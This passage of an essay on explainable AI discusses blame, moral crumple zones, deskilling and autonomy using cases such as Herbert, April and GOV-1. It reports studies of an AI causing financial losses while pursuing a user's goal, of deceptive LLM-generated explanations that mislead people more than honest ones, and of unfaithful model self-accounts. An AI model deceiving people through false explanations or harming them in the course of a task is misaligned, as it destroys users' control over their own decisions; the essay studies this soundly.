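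The blame may also fall on the people the system makes decisions about. If a bank tells an applicant what she would have to change to get a loan, it can seem that she has only herself to blame if the bank refuses her again, even though learning that she has too little collateral does not help her acquire any. Lima and colleagues fear that companies will take advantage of this, since they choose which explanations to give. A company could present the system as the decision-maker and the applicant as someone who ignored good advice, and then cite its explanations as proof that it needs no regulation.

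Lima and colleagues based this on other research into blame, intention and people's excessive trust in algorithms, not on an experiment of their own. Some of those findings could support the opposite conclusion. For example, people blame an agent less if it had good reasons, so a sensible explanation might reduce the blame on the system. The content of the explanation also affects whom people blame. If April learns that the system marked her down because people like her soon leave, she may blame the system. If she also learns that the company's directors told the developers to put loyalty first, she is more likely to blame the directors.

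Recent experiments confirm that people readily blame machines. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who gave an AI system a harmless goal. The system chose a way of achieving it that led to financial losses. Participants blamed the system more than the user, and judged it to be more of a cause of the losses and better able to foresee them. In explaining their judgements, about 20 per cent mentioned the system's autonomy and only 6 per cent its capability. This gives some support to the idea that people blame a machine because it seems to act on its own, but less to the idea that they blame it because it seems competent.

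It is reasonable to blame the user less in this story, since he asked for nothing wrong. The story also involved only the user and the system, so it cannot show that people overlook developers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes earlier research that is more relevant to that worry. In one experiment, reading about moral violations based on publicized AI failures made participants judge the AI more harshly, but did not have the same effect on their view of the people who had made, deployed or used it. The results for cars are mixed. When a human and an automated driver had both made mistakes, one study found that people blamed the automated driver less, while another found more blame for automated drivers across the situations it tested.

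People also distinguish between who is to blame and who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a further experiment in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more. If this is typical, a company could shift some of the public's anger to a machine and still be expected to pay compensation.

These findings come from comparing machines with the people around them. To test Lima and colleagues' claim, researchers would have to compare reactions to the same harmful decision with and without an explanation, and ideally with an explanation that also covers who designed the system and why. Until someone does this, the objection is a plausible hypothesis about how explanations affect blame.

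Herbert also risks ending up in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," where the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the company gives Herbert explanations for 300 applicants and an afternoon to read them. He formally had the information he needed to discover the discrimination against April, but too little time to use it, so the explanations mainly protect the company. The proposal by Baum and colleagues is fair to Herbert only if he has the time and authority to act on what he reads.

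Lima and colleagues still prefer models simple enough for people to follow from the start, and they want developers to test explanations on the people who will receive them. They also recommend recording the human decisions behind a system, from commissioning it, selecting data and testing it to its use and any later investigation. These records could replace an explanation of the system's output if the aim is to find out who was careless. They could also improve the answer April gets by showing who decided that loyalty should count for so much.

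How serious the objection is depends on why explanations matter. If they are only a tool for helping people blame the right party, a company should stop giving explanations that lead people to blame the wrong one. If April is owed an answer, the company should instead give her a better explanation. Similarly, a doctor whose patient misunderstands an accurate diagnosis has to explain it again, and can't withhold the next diagnosis because of the misunderstanding.

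### Whether a machine can answer

Coeckelbergh thinks that only humans can answer for what a machine does. He assumes, without argument, that machines lack the freedom and consciousness that responsibility requires. On his view, a technical system's explainability should serve the people who have to answer for its use. This makes answering a component of responsible conduct and explainability a tool that helps people do it.

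This also limits how much explainability is necessary. When people explain their actions, they select what the listener wants and needs to know rather than list every cause. A system therefore only has to be transparent enough for a person to give this kind of explanation, and Coeckelbergh suggests asking the people affected what they would want to hear. Some systems, such as missile defences and trading programs, act faster than anyone can think and leave no room for such an explanation. He asks whether society should allow so much automation where people can only ask "why?" when it is too late.

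Other philosophers are more willing to attribute reasons to machines. In a talk on *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons, starting from the fact that people use such systems because they work so well. In their paper on Herbert and April, Baum and colleagues treat information as a system's motivating reason if it plays the right role in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. If they are right, a machine that accurately reports this information is giving its actual reasons rather than just a useful fiction.

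But answering for a decision involves more than giving the reasons for it. Baum and colleagues expect whoever answers April to admit that the decision was discriminatory and to regret it. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition Lima and colleagues use, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. A machine may be able to explain its conduct and answer questions, but it has nothing to lose if the forum rejects its reasons, so the consequences can fall only on the people and companies behind it.

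A machine's statement of its reasons is therefore more like a cockpit recording than a captain's testimony. The recording may be more accurate, and investigators might reasonably prefer it if they could have only one. But the captain can say that she was wrong to continue the descent, and she can lose her licence for that decision. When April asks why she did not get the job, the system may be able to show her exactly how it ranked her, but she would still need Herbert or his employer to defend the ranking or admit that it was unjust.

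## Human agency in decisions shared with machines

Herbert can defend the ranking, or admit that it was unjust, only if the decision was really his and he has the judgement to see what was wrong with it. Preserving this kind of agency is the other moral concern behind Speith's claim that explainability is part of machine ethics. Cave and colleagues describe human moral agency as the capacity to make moral judgements, and the willingness and ability to use it and take responsibility for the outcome. Other writers define agency, or autonomy, more broadly. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, points out that policy recommendations differ on what the risks to autonomy are.

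Suppose a program advises nurses on whether to press patients who refuse their medicine. A nurse has control over the decision if she can accept or reject the advice for her own reasons. She has skill in moral judgement if she would usually decide well without the program. The patient has a different interest in directing his own life, and to do that he has to know enough about his illness and the hospital's plans to make plans himself.

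These abilities don't always occur together. A nurse who overrules the program out of spite has control but little skill, while a retired nurse may be very skilled but no longer have any decisions to make. Even if every nurse on the ward had both control and skill, the patient might still not know what would happen to him next.

### The automation paradox

Cave and colleagues expect machines that make moral decisions to create a problem that the economist Tim Harford has described for labour-saving machines in general. A machine that automatically corrects mistakes hides its user's incompetence. A driver with no sense of direction, for example, arrives as punctually as anyone else until the satellite navigation fails. Skilled people gradually lose their skill through lack of practice. Because machines tend to fail in unusual or complicated situations, people have to take over when the task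 is hardest. Harford's example is Air France flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded badly to a stall.

Something similar could happen on a ward where a robot decides when to accept a patient's refusal. New nurses might never learn to make this decision, and a nurse's poor judgement would go unnoticed. A well-designed robot would call a nurse for cases beyond its abilities, but she would then face only the most unusual refusals, without having practised on ordinary ones. A car that hands over a moral decision just before a crash would give its driver only a fraction of a second to make it. People may also come to feel that the machine is responsible, which would give them less reason to stay in practice.

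The comparison with flying assumes that moral judgement is a skill that people can lose. Cave and colleagues argue that it is a skill, since adults teach it to children and medical schools teach it to doctors. But people practise it almost everywhere. A pilot rarely flies by hand outside work, whereas a nurse who lets a robot handle patients' refusals still has to decide whether to tell her sister an unwelcome truth. She is more likely to lose a specialized ability, such as telling whether a patient is refusing out of fear or after careful thought, than her moral judgement as a whole.

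Some evidence suggests that doctors can lose specialized skills this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced a program to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the program, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to conditions, so another change may explain the drop. It also concerns a visual skill with a clear measure of success. A decline in nurses' judgement about refusals would be much harder to detect, because nobody can count the refusals that nurses should have accepted.

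### What explanations could do

Speith thinks explanations can help with both control and skill. As in Herbert's case, knowing the reasons for a recommendation lets people decide for themselves whether to accept it. The machine can also educate them by pointing out the relevant moral considerations. If machines one day have better moral judgement than people, people could learn from their explanations. He expects explanations to slow the loss of skill even if people come to rely on machines too much.

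An explanation can restore the nurse's control only if she reads it and is prepared to disagree. She also needs practice to keep her skill. She might learn from an explanation that a patient who refuses medicine straight after a relative's visit may be repeating the relative's fears. This is useful, but she still won't have worked out for herself what was troubling a patient. Similarly, a student who only reads worked solutions in mathematics has difficulty solving problems alone in an examination.

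Part of Speith's reply to the automation paradox does not depend on explanation. He does not intend moral machines to replace human decision-makers, and suggests that regulators could prevent this in certain areas. People who still make decisions themselves stay in practice, whether or not a machine explains its advice.

Machines that teach people about ethics might also weaken their ability to reason without help. Cave and colleagues compare a machine that works out the implications of someone's moral commitments to a pocket calculator, which extends people's ability to do sums. But many people who rely on calculators have forgotten how to do long division. A machine can also reach far more people than a wise colleague on one ward can. Cave and colleagues worry that if one algorithm governs machines in many places, its programmers may unintentionally spread their own values. Explanations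 would make those values easier to notice, but might also make people more likely to adopt them.

A machine could instead explain why people disagree. Cave and colleagues think this might help people negotiate even if some disagreements have no solution. If two nurses argue about a patient's refusal, a program could show that one doubts whether the patient understands the risk, while the other thinks he understands it and has a right to take it. The nurses would then know what to find out or discuss, and the decision would still be theirs.

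### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

If explanations restore control, people who receive them should be better at rejecting bad advice. Early experiments were discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to classify reviews as positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

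*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested ways to make people think harder about an AI's recommendations. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose how to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates. Some received the AI's recommendation in an ordinary way, such as with an explanation. Others had to decide before they saw it, wait for it or ask for it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance more than the ordinary ones, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a hospital that let its nurses choose their software might end up with the version that protects their control least.

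*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments covering many tasks. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and explanations did not significantly change that gap.

Accuracy is only an indirect measure of control, however. A nurse who weighs an explanation carefully and wrongly accepts it has controlled her decision as fully as if she had been right. When people accept more wrong answers, it suggests that many did not weigh the reasons at all, but it does not show how any one participant decided. Most of these experiments also used systems that gave one fixed explanation. A nurse can now question a language model about its advice, which might help her find weak points in the advice or only expose her to more persuasion.

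### Moral advice from a chatbot

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans before asking them to judge a dilemma about a runaway trolley. Participants' judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew that it came from a chatbot, and participants underestimated its influence.

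A reasonable person should change her mind when she hears a good argument, so being persuaded by one is not a loss of control. But it is troubling that a participant might have reached the opposite verdict if the researchers had shown her a different answer from the same chatbot. If she does not realize that the advice influenced her, she has no reason to check it.

The reasons in the advice may have mattered very little. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a later experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in which people followed advice as readily without reasons as with them. The same was true when they attributed the advice to a human adviser. Krügel and colleagues suspect that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, the explanations did not help participants resist the advice, and did little to manipulate them.

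People's answers to a brief dilemma about strangers on a railway line may be a poor guide to how a nurse treats a patient she has known for a month. The experiments also measured people's judgments while they could see the machine's advice. To find out whether people learn moral skill from explanations, researchers would have to remove the machine and test whether people who had read its explanations judged new cases better than people who had read only its verdicts.

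### Explanations that deceive

Explanations can also mislead people, as when the wicked machine talks them into accepting unethical behaviour. Cave and colleagues point out that a hacker or a simple coding error could produce such a machine by corrupting its moral reasoning, even if its designer had no malicious intent.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how persuasive false explanations are. Its 1,192 American participants each rated 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements on a scale from definitely false to definitely true. After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. Some participants received only a verdict, while others also received an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

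Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong verdict with no explanation did. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not necessarily protect people from this effect, nor did distrusting AI.

One of the false headlines claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American organization that provides abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was only that the organization had announced no such thing. The deceptive one included a nationwide bus tour, the campaign's name and a stop in Raleigh. This may be part of why the deceptive explanations worked so well, since a deceptive system can invent any amount of detail and there is often little true detail to give about an event that did not happen. The experiment may also exaggerate the difference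 between honest and deceptive explanations, because people who already think a headline is false cannot become much more skeptical when an honest system agrees with them.

Danry and colleagues generated the explanations with GPT-3, a weak model by current standards, and selected the best ones, so their study shows what a careful propagandist could do but doesn't measure how often a model would mislead people by itself. At least one of the trivia items also seems to have its labels reversed. The study counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange, which it normally is. Mistakes like this make the results for trivia harder to trust, though a few of them would not overturn the results for headlines.

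Participants did find explanations less credible when the reasons did not support the conclusion. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), therefore recommends teaching people logic. This would help against invalid arguments but not against valid arguments from false premises. If a program falsely tells a nurse that a patient has agreed to be woken for his medicine, she may reason correctly and still wake him without his consent. To catch the error, she has to be able to ask the patient or check his notes.

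A false explanation can damage a nurse's control over a decision more than silence would. If she follows unexplained advice, she knows that she is deferring to a machine, but if she believes a false explanation, she thinks she is acting on a good reason of her own. The philosopher Rae Langton makes a similar point about a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan. The lender thinks he is lending his money, but he is giving it away without having chosen to. Language models' accounts of their own choices are sometimes unfaithful, and even without malice, such an account would leave the nurse just as mistaken about what she was endorsing.

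### Decisions nobody can follow

Some decisions may be too complicated for any honest explanation to give people control. Cave and colleagues imagine machines that start with easily understood tasks in schools and care homes and do them well. Police officers and town planners then consult more sophisticated systems, and delegate more to them as the systems' record improves. Eventually machines decide matters such as those concerning the human genome, which affect many people over long periods and involve more trade-offs than anyone can follow. People enjoy the benefits, but nobody understands what the machines are doing.

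Such a machine could still explain itself by simplifying, as an adult simplifies a moral argument for a small child. A child who hears that an injection will stop her getting ill learns something true and relevant. But she can't tell whether the doctor has weighed the side effects properly, and the adults would go ahead even if she objected. An explanation like this may comfort people or satisfy their curiosity without giving them control over the decision.

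Speith is more hopeful. He suggests that people could judge whether a superintelligent machine was acting for their benefit if it could explain its actions in terms they understand. Something similar already happens with large human projects. A minister who cannot check the mathematics of a flood model can still understand that a proposed barrier would protect the city but harm two villages, and can reject it for that reason. This works when a few large trade-offs account for most of what is at stake. If the decision is the sum of a million small ones, any short summary will leave out most of what people might have objected to.

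Cave and colleagues have a more disturbing worry, that people who stop using their moral judgement might no longer know what it would mean for the machines to fail. Drivers can see whether the traffic is moving, but to tell whether a change to the human genome was a mistake, people need some idea of what makes a human life go well. If they had lost the habit of thinking about this, they could ask the machine, but then they would be judging its decisions by its own standard. Some people would accept this in return for good results. Anyone who would not has to keep machines out of such decisions, or at least keep people arguing about what the machines should aim at.

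### Protecting control and skill by other means

Keeping machines out of a decision protects human control without explaining anything. The nurse who decides about a refusal herself has her own reasons and no recommendation to understand. Under the replacement test, she has complete control without any contribution from explainability.

A right of veto is a weaker safeguard than forced deliberation. The nurse can stop the program, but if she doesn't know why it recommends something, she may have no better grounds for stopping it than Herbert had for overruling his. Forced deliberation gives her grounds because she has to form her own view first. If the program's recommendation differs from her view, she can look at the patient again, as Herbert could reread April's application.

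Sometimes a person using a program's advice will look again and still not know what to do. Brand and Nannini would say that if she then follows unexplained advice, she acts as the program's instrument, not as an agent. But people can also exercise control by choosing whom to rely on. A passenger who takes a taxi in an unfamiliar city is still an agent, even if she cannot follow the driver's route. Cheon cites Floridi and Cowls's principle that people should keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves, and may give up others for good reasons such as better results.

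To delegate sensibly, the nurse has to know when the program is reliable. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) treats the lack of reliable signs of failure as a threat to people's autonomy in their own area of expertise. If a warning showed that the program had data on very few patients with dementia, she could decide not to rely on it for such a patient, even without knowing how it had reached its advice. The paper also warns that working with a system can gradually change what people value without their noticing. A nurse might come to care more about whether patients take their medicine than about whether they agreed to. Although a warning about missing data would not reveal this change, regular discussions with colleagues who don't use the program might.

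People can also maintain their skill without explanations. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and a hospital could have its nurses handle every fifth refusal without the program's help, then discuss the cases. If the nurses stayed as perceptive as before, they would have lost nothing by not reading the program's explanations. Moral skill includes understanding reasons, but nurses can learn these from patients, colleagues and books.

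*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, as another way to secure the benefits people want from explanations. This is reasonable for control and skill, because a hospital can measure how often nurses accept bad advice from a program and test how well they manage without it. Explanation is therefore a tool for protecting control and skill, and not an especially reliable one on the evidence so far.

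### Directing one's own life

Explanation is less likely to fail the replacement test when the agency in question belongs to the people a machine makes decisions about. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a program, GOV-1, that selects candidates for all government jobs from their answers to a questionnaire. No team of people and no other program could choose better. Applicants can have their case reconsidered without AI, the government is accountable for any mistakes, and people have good reason to trust the program. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs applicants' answers.

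A student who wants a government job therefore doesn't know whether to go on an international exchange or work for higher grades. She may have given up her role in the student union to take an extra mathematics course, when the union would have helped her more. She also can't decide how much of her time the job is worth compared with a family, her friends or learning the sitar. Vaassen concludes that an opaque system can undermine people's autonomy even if it is reliable, fair and open to challenge. He understands autonomy as people's ability to shape their lives according to their own plans and preferences.

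This argument, like Vredenburgh's for a right to explanation, applies equally to human decision-makers, such as a committee with secret criteria. Vaassen notes that a survey of more than 100 texts on explainable AI found 28 aims for it, but protecting the autonomy of the people whose lives the systems affect was not among them. Some of the texts discussed only the autonomy of the people who use the systems.

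One might object that autonomy depends on how people form their plans, not on whether the plans work. On this view, a student who chooses political science because she reasonably but wrongly thinks GOV-1 favors it over physics is still choosing for herself. Vaassen replies that even John Christman, who defends an account of this kind, thinks a person may lack autonomy if a manipulator has distorted her information. But GOV-1 leaves the student ignorant rather than deceiving her, and people are ignorant of many things that affect their lives without being any less autonomous. Vaassen's case is strongest where the outcome matters a great deal to the student's plans and somebody could tell her how the selection works.

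The student only needs to know how changes in her application would affect the result, just as someone can use a volume knob without understanding the electronics. It would be useless to tell her that her answers activated node 64879508 in the network, or to describe a pattern that holds for only a handful of applicants. Researchers can look for useful patterns from outside the system, as they do with LIME, though they may mistake a correlation for a cause. They should also offer her several options, since the smallest change for the program may not be the easiest one for her. An evening course in business English, for example, would be harder for an applicant who has children to look after in the evenings.

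GOV-1 is almost a replacement test, because Vaassen has supplied most of the benefits of explanation by other means. To complete it, suppose a benevolent official secretly adjusts the rules so that every student ends up in the career she would have reached if she had known how the selection worked. The student in GOV-1 gets her government job, but she has not steered her life towards it, just as a child with a toy steering wheel has not driven the car, even if her father is taking her where she wanted to go. To steer something, a person has to know roughly what her actions will do. This knowledge is part of directing one's life, so something that merely produced the same results could not replace it.

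Someone who cares only about results will again say that nothing is missing. Understanding can be part of directing a life even when it is incomplete. People who marry or emigrate don't know how it will turn out, but they usually understand something about what they are choosing, and they learn more as they go along. This is a reply to those who may cite such choices to argue that people direct their lives quite well on guesswork.

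Understanding also matters when people have no influence over the outcome. An applicant in a visa lottery knows that nothing she does will improve her chances, and she can plan for both results. If an opaque program made the decision, she might spend years trying to influence it. Similarly, Avati and colleagues proposed a neural network that predicts whether a patient will die within three to twelve months, so that doctors can consider palliative care. The patient may be unable to change the forecast, but he can decide how to spend the time. For this, he mostly needs to understand his illness. If his heart is failing, knowing that will help him plan, but knowing how the network used his records may not.

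Like the advice to Pamuk's parents to move house, Vaassen's patterns show people how to get a result, but not why anyone thinks the result should depend on what they do. If the student learns that GOV-1 favours people who stay in the student union, she can rejoin. To decide whether to accept a selection process that rewards this or campaign against it, she also has to know why the government thinks union experience is relevant to the job. If directing one's life includes judging the terms other people set for it, the patterns alone are not enough.

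*Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems* accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle, but allows that a lack of explanation can sometimes be justified. A patient might sensibly prefer an opaque program that finds more matching kidneys to a transparent one that finds fewer. He would lose some of his ability to plan his life but have a better chance of surviving.

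Even if understanding is part of directing one's life, explaining need not be part of machine ethics, because people can explain what a machine does. The government could publish a guide for applicants, as long as somebody can find out how GOV-1 selects people, just as a hospital's director can explain what a robot did.

A care robot that helps a woman recover from a stroke might decide each day when she may walk to the garden. Even if it is always right, she can't tell her daughter when to visit if it blocks the door on some afternoons and opens it on others without explanation. But if it tells her that she can go out whenever her blood pressure has been steady since the morning, she can check the reading herself at noon and ring her daughter.
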